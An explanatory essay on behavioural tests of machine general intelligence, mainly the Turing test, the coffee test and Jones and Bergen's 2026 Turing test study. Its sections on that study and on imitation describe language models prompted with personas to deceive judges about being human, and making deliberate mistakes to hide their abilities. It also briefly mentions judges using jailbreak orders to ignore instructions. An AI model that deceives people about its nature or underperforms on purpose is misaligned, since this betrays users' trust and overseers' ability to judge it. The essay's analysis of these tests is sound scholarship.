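# Behavioural tests of general intelligence and what they measure

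## What are these tests, and what is passing one supposed to show?

A behavioural test of general intelligence is a task people give a machine to judge from its behaviour whether it is generally intelligent. General intelligence means the capacity to handle or learn a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though researchers dispute its exact meaning. A machine with that capacity would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term caught on around 2000 among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Alan Turing had described the best-known test much earlier, in 1950. Rival tests have followed, several from people who thought Turing's measured the wrong thing.

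### Four proposals

Luke Muehlhauser collected four of the tests in *What is AGI?*, a 2013 explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He listed them from what he thought was easiest to hardest: holding a conversation, making coffee, earning a university degree, and doing a job.

The conversation test comes from a parlour game that Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A man and a woman type answers to an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version now usually called the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Typing hides looks and voices, but the judge may raise any subject, which is the reason for thinking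 that the game tests general ability. Turing's own sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Muehlhauser chose a harder version, the expected terms of the $100,000 Loebner Prize, under which a program would have to fool half the judges over thirty minutes and also interpret pictures and sound.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2007 that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in a 2009 workshop on AGI turned the remark into a test, and Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the rules in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose occupant has no connection with the robot's makers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the occupant's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask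 questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues think most ten-year-olds could do this reliably with a little experience.

Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the term AGI, proposed the degree test in 2012: a robot should enrol at a university, take classes like other students, and graduate. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, had proposed a more demanding "employment test" in 2005 to replace Turing's, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces. Machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress. His sample of jobs includes receptionist, roofer's helper, paralegal and marriage counsellor. His reply to colleagues who would call this far too hard was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Muehlhauser notes that machines need only be able to do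 the jobs, whether or not anyone employs them. Nilsson's list also includes housekeeping cleaner, so the coffee test is in effect a small part of the employment test.

### Why anyone wants a test

No definition of general intelligence is widely enough accepted to settle whether a machine has it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication Huxiu, compares OpenAI's definition with three others, based on how efficiently a system learns, its profile of cognitive abilities and how much it speeds up research. These definitions give conflicting verdicts on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The article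 takes the disagreement as a sign that AGI has not arrived, since a real arrival would end the argument. That does not follow, because people who define AGI differently can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about what to call it.

Mark Waser, an AGI researcher, noted that AGI has no consensus definition, yet everyone believes they will recognise it when it appears. A test gives people with that confidence something to check together. Turing wanted one for much the same reason. He wrote that working out what "think" means from how people use the word would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a game. A commenter on the online essay *The flawed Turing test* adds that Turing needed a result that would persuade die-hards on both sides. If a computer did well in an ordinary examination,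 sceptics would say that its programmers had built a brittle facade of knowledge, and if it did badly, enthusiasts would say that it had not had time to prepare.

The answer has had practical consequences too. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained a clause that the arrival of AGI would trigger, and Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced it. Mitchell points out that policies which refer to AGI will apply differently depending on whose definition a government adopts. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought so as well. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra's record with the classic tests, but conceded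 that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

### The vocabulary of testing

Much of the vocabulary for discussing these tests comes from psychologists, who have struggled for more than a century to measure intelligence in people. The driving test illustrates most of these terms.

A *construct* is the unobserved trait that a test's designers want to measure. For a driving test, it is the ability to drive safely in any traffic. An examiner can't watch every journey a learner will make, so the examiner watches one drive as a *proxy test*, which is a task that serves as a sign of a capacity nobody can observe directly. A *false pass* is a pass by someone or something that lacks the capacity, such as a learner who has rehearsed the examiner's usual route and would be dangerous on any other. A *false failure* is a failure by someone or something that has the capacity but that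 something else holds back, such as a good driver who stalls twice from nerves.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait. For the driving test, useful evidence would be whether people who pass comfortably later have fewer crashes than people who barely pass. An *operational definition* instead defines a trait by the procedure for detecting it. Drink-driving laws, for example, count anyone above a set breathalyser reading as over the limit, even if they feel steady.

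Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that it is really hard to know that a test measures what one cares about. This is the problem of construct validity, and Turing's game is a good example. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) recalls an old complaint that the game tests humanity and not intelligence as such. Critics who make this complaint can accept the game's results and dispute only what they measure.

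### Definition, evidence and goal

People treat these tests as a definition of general intelligence, as evidence for it, or as a goal for engineers to work towards, and they often shift between these uses. An objection that defeats one use may not apply to another.

If "generally intelligent" is defined as able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, then no robot can pass the test without being generally intelligent. A critic can only object that the definition fails to capture what people meant by the words. Muehlhauser calls all four of his tests operational definitions, but he does not use them so strictly. He first explains general intelligence as the capacity to reach goals efficiently across many domains and to carry learning from one domain to another, and then writes that a robot which made the coffee should "perhaps" count as having it. He is therefore talking about the test as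 evidence of general intelligence rather than as a definition of it.

It is less clear whether Turing meant his game as a definition of thinking or as evidence of it. He called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which sounds as if he was substituting a definition. Yet he also granted, as a very strong objection, that a machine might lose the game because it does something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what a person does. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would lose too, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing was conceding that a machine could think and still fail, which makes sense only if thinking is something more than winning the game. He answered that the objection would not matter if a machine did win. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007),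 which compares a range of proposals, distinguishes tests from definitions. It classes the Turing test and its variants as tests, and "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure of success across a wide range of environments, as a definition. It classes a few proposals, including the use of psychometric tests on machines, as both.

A test used as a research goal is judged by a different standard. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, asks whether a test helps researchers make progress. Adams and colleagues offer the coffee test as one of seven milestones on a road map for the field, and stress that they are not proposing a contest. Wozniak also came to use the task as a goal. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup of coffee in his house. A task can be a useful goal even if passing it is poor evidence of general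 intelligence. Chess turned out to be a poor sign of general intelligence, but the AI researcher Joanna Bryson told Scientific American that narrow projects such as teaching computers to play games later helped to advance machine intelligence.

Most of the argument over these tests is about evidence. In his lecture slides, Nilsson asks whether computers can be intelligent, then asks "How would we know?" and lists the Turing test and the employment test underneath. Asking this question treats passing a test as a sign of intelligence, which is distinct from passing the test.

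### How much a pass is worth

The worth of a sign depends on how often it turns up when the thing itself is absent. For a test of general intelligence, this comes down to a comparison of two probabilities, the likelihood ratio:

P(pass | general) / P(pass | not general)

The top line is the chance that a generally intelligent system would pass, and the bottom line is the chance that a system without general intelligence would pass, which is the false-pass rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is generally intelligent after it passes are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

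How strongly a pass supports the claim that a system is generally intelligent depends on how often narrow systems also pass. Suppose we give a system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent before the test, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a general system would pass 90% of the time. If narrow systems pass only 1% of the time, a general system is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 times as likely to pass as a narrow one. A pass then multiplies the odds by 90, to 10 to 1, and raises the probability to about 91%. If narrow systems pass half the time, the ratio is only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so the same result raises the odds to 1 to 5 and the probability to about 17%.

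It may be easier to count. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are general and 900 are not.

| Assumed pass rates | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is general | Chance that a system that failed is general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 90%, narrow 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% | 1% |
| General 90%, narrow 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% | 2% |
| General 30%, narrow 1% | 30 | 9 | 77% | 7% |

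The last row illustrates false failures. Suppose most general systems have clumsy hands, so only 30% of them pass a household test. A pass is still strong evidence that a system is general, but a failure is weak evidence that it isn't, lowering the probability of generality only from 10% to 7%. Nilsson's test has an extreme version of this problem if a single machine must hold every job on the list. Muehlhauser admits that probably no single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations, and humans are the standard example of general intelligence. He replies that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train itself for all of them much faster. These calculations also treat systems as either general or not, though generality surely comes in degrees. That simplification doesn't affect the main point that a pass rate among general systems, however high,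 cannot make a test informative on its own.

### The designers' estimate

The people who devised the coffee test reasoned in much the same way. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account by the participant who proposed the test, the 2009 workshop began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do "but that no hand-coded 'narrow AI' could do". They wanted a test that a general intelligence would be likely to pass and other systems would almost never pass. The group objected that the Turing test set too high a bar and required fooling a judge as well as showing basic intelligence.

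The case for the coffee test rested on cost. According to the account, engineers could program most of the necessary skills by hand, but building a coffee maker into the robot would be far cheaper. The only economical way to do the task properly would therefore be to give the robot general learning skills, which would serve for any similar chore. Adams and colleagues repeat the argument and conclude that the test "would be extremely difficult to cheat". The argument is sensible, but it covers only two ways of building the robot, hand-written routines and general learning. It leaves out a robot that learns about kitchens from an enormous number of examples and learns little else. If engineers can build that at a reasonable price, the chance that a robot without general intelligence passes the test is no longer close to zero.

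Estimates of this kind have a poor record. Muehlhauser quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They cautioned that there might be a trick, as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg, that played excellent chess and explained nothing about thought, but they saw no sign of one. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still believed that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not readily apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Muehlhauser's other example is driverless cars. He writes that if he had been working in the 1960s, he might well have taken a car as capable as Google's for a sign of AGI,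 because driving calls for independent action at speed in a complex and uncertain world. Google's engineers built such a car partly by mapping almost every road in advance.

In that case, much of the intelligence belonged to the engineers. Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that today's generative models likewise succeed because people have already solved most of the problem and left the machine only simple computations. One can accept this as the reason a system passed a particular test without accepting his further conclusion that such models cannot lead to general intelligence.

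The central criticism of the classic tests is that their designers underestimated how easily a system without general competence could pass, usually because they could think of only the human way to do the task. The criticism matters more now that machines have begun to pass. A robot arm has made coffee in a laboratory kitchen, and Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that a language model passed a five-minute version of Turing's test.

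Critics who call a pass false also need some reason, apart from the pass itself, to think that the system is not general. Otherwise any test becomes worthless on the day a machine passes it. Deep Blue was plainly not general, because it could only play chess, but the case of language models is disputed. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in Scientific American in September 2026, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering language brings a broad capacity with it. If he is right, hardly any system could pass Turing's test by holding an open-ended conversation without being general. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. His objection concerns how a system acquired its abilities, which the transcript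 of a conversation does not show. Further evidence has to come from outside the test, for instance from how the same system handles tasks unlike any it has met.

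## What does a machine show by passing as human in conversation?

Turing required his machine to fool the judge only as often as a man pretending to be a woman would, so it could pass even if the judge sometimes detected it. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh to make it more human, and he did not want to penalise it for losing a beauty contest, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

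Turing did not make clear what the machine should pretend to be. If the rules of his original imitation game still apply, a woman and a machine both claim to be the woman, and the judge, who is looking for differences between the sexes, may never suspect a machine. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), call this the gender test and think it is what Turing literally described. They use "species test" for the now standard contest, in which a person and a machine both claim to be human.

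### Turing's forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the game well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

People have often taken this forecast for a pass mark. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and reports followed that it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discounts such reports because the trials were very small and a program called PC Therapist had already fooled half of its judges in 1991. More importantly, the forecast is separate from the test, which can be run with a different conversation length or a different required share of mistakes by the judges. Researchers now usually set the pass mark at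 50%, the share of mistakes a judge would make by guessing.

### The case for open questioning

The best argument for the test is that the judge may ask anything and follow up any answer. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a witness has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The judge asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the witness replies that it would not scan. The judge suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the judge says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the witness answers that a winter's day means a typical one. These few questions cover metre, flattery, Dickens and the ordinary meaning of a phrase, and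 because each one follows from the previous answer, a programmer could not have prepared for that particular sequence.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1985), in *Can Machines Think?*, argued that people misjudge the size of this task by orders of magnitude. A reader's review of his collected essays, *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), summarises his argument that intelligent conversation draws on experience of the world, humour, a grasp of why someone is asking, and countless other things that people do too easily to notice. A machine without them would soon be detected. In terms of the likelihood ratio, Dennett claims that systems without general intelligence would almost never pass, so a pass would be very strong evidence of general intelligence. He also thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass.

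Many philosophers who reject the test in theory still find this argument appealing. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) wrote that philosophers conventionally regard the test as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence. The best-known reason is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table. Yet Shieber felt that if a machine passed a full-fledged test, only "orneriness" would make anyone deny that it was intelligent.

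Dennett's argument depends on what a judge could ask. The value of an actual pass depends on what the judges did ask.

### The 2026 experiment

The best evidence on this question comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, covered only five-minute games, and the published paper adds fifteen-minute ones.

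Each judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to say which was the person. Earlier studies had often used a two-party version, in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. The three-party version is easier for the judge, who can compare the machine with a real person instead of a mental picture of one, and who knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. In earlier three-party tests, judges had picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

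Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played four rounds as judge and four as witness. A typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, so a judge could ask each witness about four questions. The software briefly delayed the machines' replies so that their speed would not give them away.

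Three of the systems were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA follows simple rules. In its best-known script, it plays a psychotherapist, picking out keywords in what the user types and rephrasing the user's words as a question. People nevertheless attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the judges were paying attention.

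Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. They also gave the models the rules, a description of the screen and some recent news. In some games, they used an additional "persona prompt" instructing GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results show what the best combination they found could do.

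A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the judge took it for the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
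| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat its human competitors by a clear margin in both groups, and LLaMa roughly matched them. Without the persona, both models usually lost, though on Prolific their win rates were not significantly below 50%. Thirty percent would be a poor pass mark, since both models cleared it without the persona and ELIZA came within three points of it on Prolific.

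The fifteen-minute study used 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead. It won 89 of its 150 games (59.3%), only marginally more than if judges had guessed. Because the model changed, the study doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 would have kept its larger lead in longer conversations. LLaMa is the only language model that played both versions, and its win rate on Prolific fell from 65% to 56%. With so few games, that drop could be chance. But judges in the five-minute study also did better against LLaMa in longer games, so extra time may help judges a little.

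### How firm the result is

Hayes and Ford objected in 1995 to any experiment of this form because the machine succeeds when judges fail to find a difference, which could happen because the machine is perfect or because the judges are lazy. The results for ELIZA partly address this objection. Judges correctly chose the person over ELIZA 77% of the time in the short games and 83% in the long ones, so most of them were trying. But a judge who can spot a 1960s chatbot may still miss subtler signs of a machine.

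A tie is also hard to establish with samples this small. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates. Given the usual margin of error, that result is compatible with judges picking the person 64% of the time. The result for GPT-4.5 is firmer, because judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

Judges in Jones and Bergen's test mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Reversing their verdicts would make them right 73% of the time, so they could tell the two apart even though they mislabelled them, and GPT-4.5 was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat another in the same test. They suggest that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. On their account, a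 win rate measures how well the person or machine being judged fits the judge's idea of a human, or fails to fit the judge's idea of a machine.

### What the judges went by

The transcripts support that account. Judges made small talk, for example about the witness's day or job, in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of all games. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that make up most of Turing's own examples. (A game could count in more than one category.) Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation, though some could only report a gut feeling.

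So the judges hardly used the freedom on which Dennett's argument rests, perhaps with good reason. Jones and Bergen think people may no longer expect logic or arithmetic to separate humans from machines, because computers are so good at both. A judge who wants to win should ask about whatever still separates the two, and in 2026 that is rarely intelligence in the ordinary sense. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness."

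The effect of the persona prompt is the best evidence for his conclusion. The prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without changing the model's knowledge or ability to reason. If a score can double while the trait it is meant to measure stays fixed, much of the score must come from something else. The results at the bottom of the table also support his conclusion, because GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA even though it can write working programs and explain a tax form and ELIZA can't.

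Jones and Bergen argue that the models did not pass by superficial tricks. In a three-party test, they say, a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with, and slang and lower-case letters alone won't achieve that. They seem to be right, since ELIZA never came close to 50%, and every system that passed could talk sensibly about whatever came up. A pass is therefore good evidence of flexible command of ordinary conversation. Whether it is evidence of anything broader depends on how much else that command requires, which the experiment did not examine.

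They also deny that needing a persona prompt undermines the pass, since every AI system needs instructions and engineers could train the same behaviour into a model. But the models usually failed when told only to convince the judge, and succeeded once researchers had supplied a persona that worked. Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like." Figuring out how to reach an unfamiliar goal is close to what people mean by general intelligence, so the failures without the persona may be more informative than the passes with it. The failures aren't conclusive, though, because companies train these models to behave as polite assistants, and a model might keep to that manner because of that training even if it could have worked out a better one.

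### French's questions about everyday associations

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepted that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. He objected that only a machine that had lived a human life could pass, which made the test useless for detecting any other sort of intelligence. He compared it to a test for flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there watch a seagull and a machine on radar screens, and certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell the two apart. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses.

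French proposed catching machines with "subcognitive" questions, which reveal the unconscious associations a person builds up over a lifetime. Some are about invented words, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers find "Flugblogs" awful and "Flugly" rather sweet, because "Flugly" calls up "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". In other questions, the respondent rates one ordinary thing as another, such as dry leaves as hiding places or pens as weapons. The judge puts the questions to a sample of people before the test, then to both witnesses, and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

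He thought it impossible to ban such questions as unfair, because any question that tests the ability to draw analogies or sort things into categories depends on the same associations, however innocent it looks. A judge could even detect physical differences through typed questions alone. For example, a being just like us but with eyes on its knees would have different associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways.

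The 2026 results count against French's prediction, since machines that had never tasted strawberries or fallen off a bicycle passed. But French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, restricted the claim to a "rigorously administered" test. Five minutes of small talk hardly meets that standard, and none of the judges had survey results to draw on.

Still, the experiment also casts doubt on his reasoning. Judges' questions about human experiences were among their least effective. Jones and Bergen attribute this to the models having learned from a vast amount of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. French considered only two ways a machine could acquire human associations, by living as a human or by having a programmer enter them one by one. He did not consider that it could learn them from what millions of people have written. The designers of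 the coffee test overlooked the same possibility.

French's scoring rule has another weakness. Any one person's ratings will differ from the average, because people have different tastes and childhoods. A model that has learned the habits of a whole population might come closer to the average than the human witness does, and under the rule the machine would then be judged the human. Only an experiment could settle whether current models do this, but French was too confident that the closer match would "almost certainly be the human."

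French's broader point is that the test detects human intelligence, not intelligence in general. This point does not depend on his prediction, and Jones and Bergen have reached much the same view by experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this is no objection to Turing, who claimed only that a machine that converses as we do probably has intelligence like ours, not that everything intelligent could converse that way. This answer defends treating a pass as evidence of intelligence, but it also means accepting that a failure shows very little.

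### Imitation as a goal

Hayes and Ford worried more about what engineers would build to pass the test than about what a pass would prove. The machine has to talk like a human and also persuade the judge that its human rival is the impostor, so it must keep track of the impression it is making and lie whenever that helps. Anyone who adopts the test as a research goal, they wrote, will end up making "not an artificial intelligence, but an artificial con artist." One winner of the Loebner Prize, the annual contest based on the test, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human speed. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, had already concluded from the first contest that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any useful result.

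The persona prompt fits this description well. It disguised the model as a person, and that made the difference between losing and winning. Cameron Jones told UC San Diego that the test "is a game about lying for the models."

Hayes and Ford also drew a comparison with flight. Inventors spent centuries copying feathers and flapping wings, and made quick progress only after they stopped imitating birds and worked on lift and stability separately. On this view, disguising a computer's inhuman talents to pass a Turing test is like gluing a beak onto an aeroplane. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, likewise urged the field to build computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

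Two of their other claims have held up less well. The first was that the test could register only complete success, but Jones and Bergen's win rates distinguish systems that nearly pass from those that don't come close. These rates measure how human a system seems, though, and GPT-4o scored close to ELIZA, which is a reason not to read them as measures of intelligence. The second was that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, but it would be useful for fraud or for replacing people in jobs that consist of short conversations. Jones and Bergen value the test partly because it directly measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing.

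The judges' standards have kept shifting, as predicted. When ELIZA was new, its replies struck some people as human. By the time of the Loebner contests, judges recognised a program at once if it resembled ELIZA. Some took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. In 2026 ELIZA won some of its games because judges found it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. ELIZA's rules had hardly changed in sixty years, so the difference in its reception came from the judges. Win rates from different decades therefore can't be compared directly.

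### Machines that have to hide what they can do

A machine that answers hard sums instantly and correctly will lose Turing's game. Turing knew this and said that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. One of his sample answers may illustrate this. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and gives 105,621, which is a hundred too low.

Today's models have a harder version of the same problem because their knowledge of nearly every subject exceeds an ordinary person's. In Jones and Bergen's study, verdicts were especially likely to be correct when the judge had noticed a gap in a witness's knowledge and concluded that the witness was human. To pass, a model therefore has to predict what an ordinary person would not know and answer as if it had the same gaps. Doing this well takes some understanding of people, so it has some value as evidence.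 But a machine with that understanding may still fail because nobody told it to hide anything, or because its makers trained it not to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which a judge could expose by asking whether it was a machine. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges asked witnesses directly whether they were human in 19% of the games.

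These would be false failures, and the effect can be large. GPT-4o won 21% of its games here without a persona, but in an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and others, judges took it for human 77% of the time when it had one. The two-party version is easier for a machine, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the low score is plainly weak evidence of what GPT-4o can do.

### Stricter conversations

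Defenders of the test can reply that a student asking four questions is a weak version of it. One reader of the 2025 paper objected that nobody should say AI had passed until it had passed under further conditions. Jones and Bergen claim only that their models passed the usual version, and they list several ways to make it harder. Judges could talk for an hour or more. Researchers could recruit experts in AI or psychology, pay them for correct verdicts, or let them practise and tell them after each game whether they were right.

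Longer conversations would add the most to a test of general intelligence. In five minutes a judge can sample what a witness already knows, but in several hours the judge could also test whether the witness can learn, by teaching it an invented game and returning to it later with altered rules. The judge could also check whether stories from the first hour were still consistent in the third. Tripling the time to fifteen minutes did not change the verdict on the models, but judges still made small talk rather than teaching the witnesses anything.

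Expert judges would make a false pass less likely, though it is not obvious who counts as an expert. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made people in the study reliably better at spotting a machine. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it has been told. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been more skilful in general.

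If experts learned to catch every machine this way, they would be detecting a quirk of present-day language models, which need not be a lack of intelligence. A person who reacts to gibberish with puzzlement and a model that reacts with a cheerful guess differ in manner, and either might be better at learning a new trade. Making it harder for machines to pass as human therefore reduces false passes but increases false failures. Lengthening the conversation has the same drawback, unless the judge spends the time on what the witness can learn and do.

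In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which does not require a machine to pass as human. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. For instance, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

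Ng keeps Turing's idea of a judge who can set any task and adapt it to what happens, which Dennett's argument depends on. He contrasts this with benchmarks whose questions are fixed beforehand, because developers end up tuning their models to them. The machine no longer has to feign ignorance or type slowly, so it is no longer wrongly failed for being honest or fast. Because the trial includes training, it also gives evidence about learning that a short chat cannot.

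The proposal leaves much of the difficulty to the judge. A machine that does well in a call centre has shown that it can learn that job, but only further trials could show whether it can learn others. Ng does not specify how many jobs a machine must do, how different they must be, or how to compare its work with a professional's. Any test of paid work faces these problems. If judges kept choosing call centres, a company could pass by building a very good call-centre machine. To prevent this, Ng's judges, like Turing's, would have to use the freedom the test gives them to vary what they ask of the machine.

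## What does a robot show by making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen?

A robot passes the coffee test by making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the occupant of the house can check the result by tasting it. The robot doesn't have to pretend to be human or hide what it can do. The test also covers seeing, moving and handling things, which a typed conversation leaves out. What a pass shows about general intelligence depends on how much of this work requires it, and how much a robot could manage after practising one chore.

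### From prediction to test

Wozniak made his remark in a PC World piece of 19 July 2007. Goertzel and colleagues wrote the best-known short form of the test, which MIRI quotes, in 2012. In it, a robot has to go into an average American house and "figure out how to make coffee", which includes identifying the machine, working out what its buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet. The fuller rules from Adams and colleagues add an occupant whom the robot can question. Both versions depend on the robot not knowing the house or the machine when it arrives, because a robot that already had the floor plan and the machine's manual could make an identical cup and show much less.

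The chore has at least five parts, which draw on different abilities.

| Part | What the robot has to do | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the kitchen | Move through rooms it has no map of and guess what lies behind each door | Navigation, vision, knowledge of how people lay out houses |
| Identifying the machine | Recognise a filter machine or a stovetop pot, or notice that there is only a kettle and a jar of instant | Vision, knowledge of what objects are for |
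| Working out the controls | Find the power button and the water tank from labels, shapes and trial presses | Reading, reasoning about causes, experiment |
| Handling objects | Open a cupboard, scoop, pour, carry a full cup | Dexterity, balance, control of force |
| Recovering from errors | Notice that nothing is dripping, find out why and try something else | Attention to results, memory, replanning |

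The robot must complete all of the first four parts to make coffee, so even modest failure rates compound. A robot that completes each part 90% of the time would make coffee on only 66% of its visits (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming that the failures are independent. Perfecting one of the four would raise that to 73%. Recovering from errors would help more. If the robot noticed every failure and could retry once with the same odds, it would complete each part 99% of the time and all four 96% of the time.

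Recovery can depend on having a record of past actions. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest for robot controllers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to put a block into a box. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the model succeeded in all four layouts when it had access to its own history and in only two when it didn't. In the failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts is a tiny sample, but the repetition suggests that the missing history mattered.

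### Moravec's paradox

A chore seemed a good test partly because of Moravec's paradox. Ma explains in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* that high-level reasoning takes an AI system little computation, while basic perception and movement take a great deal. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in the 1980s and attributed it to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent. People notice the effort of reasoning but overlook seeing and moving, which work without effort.

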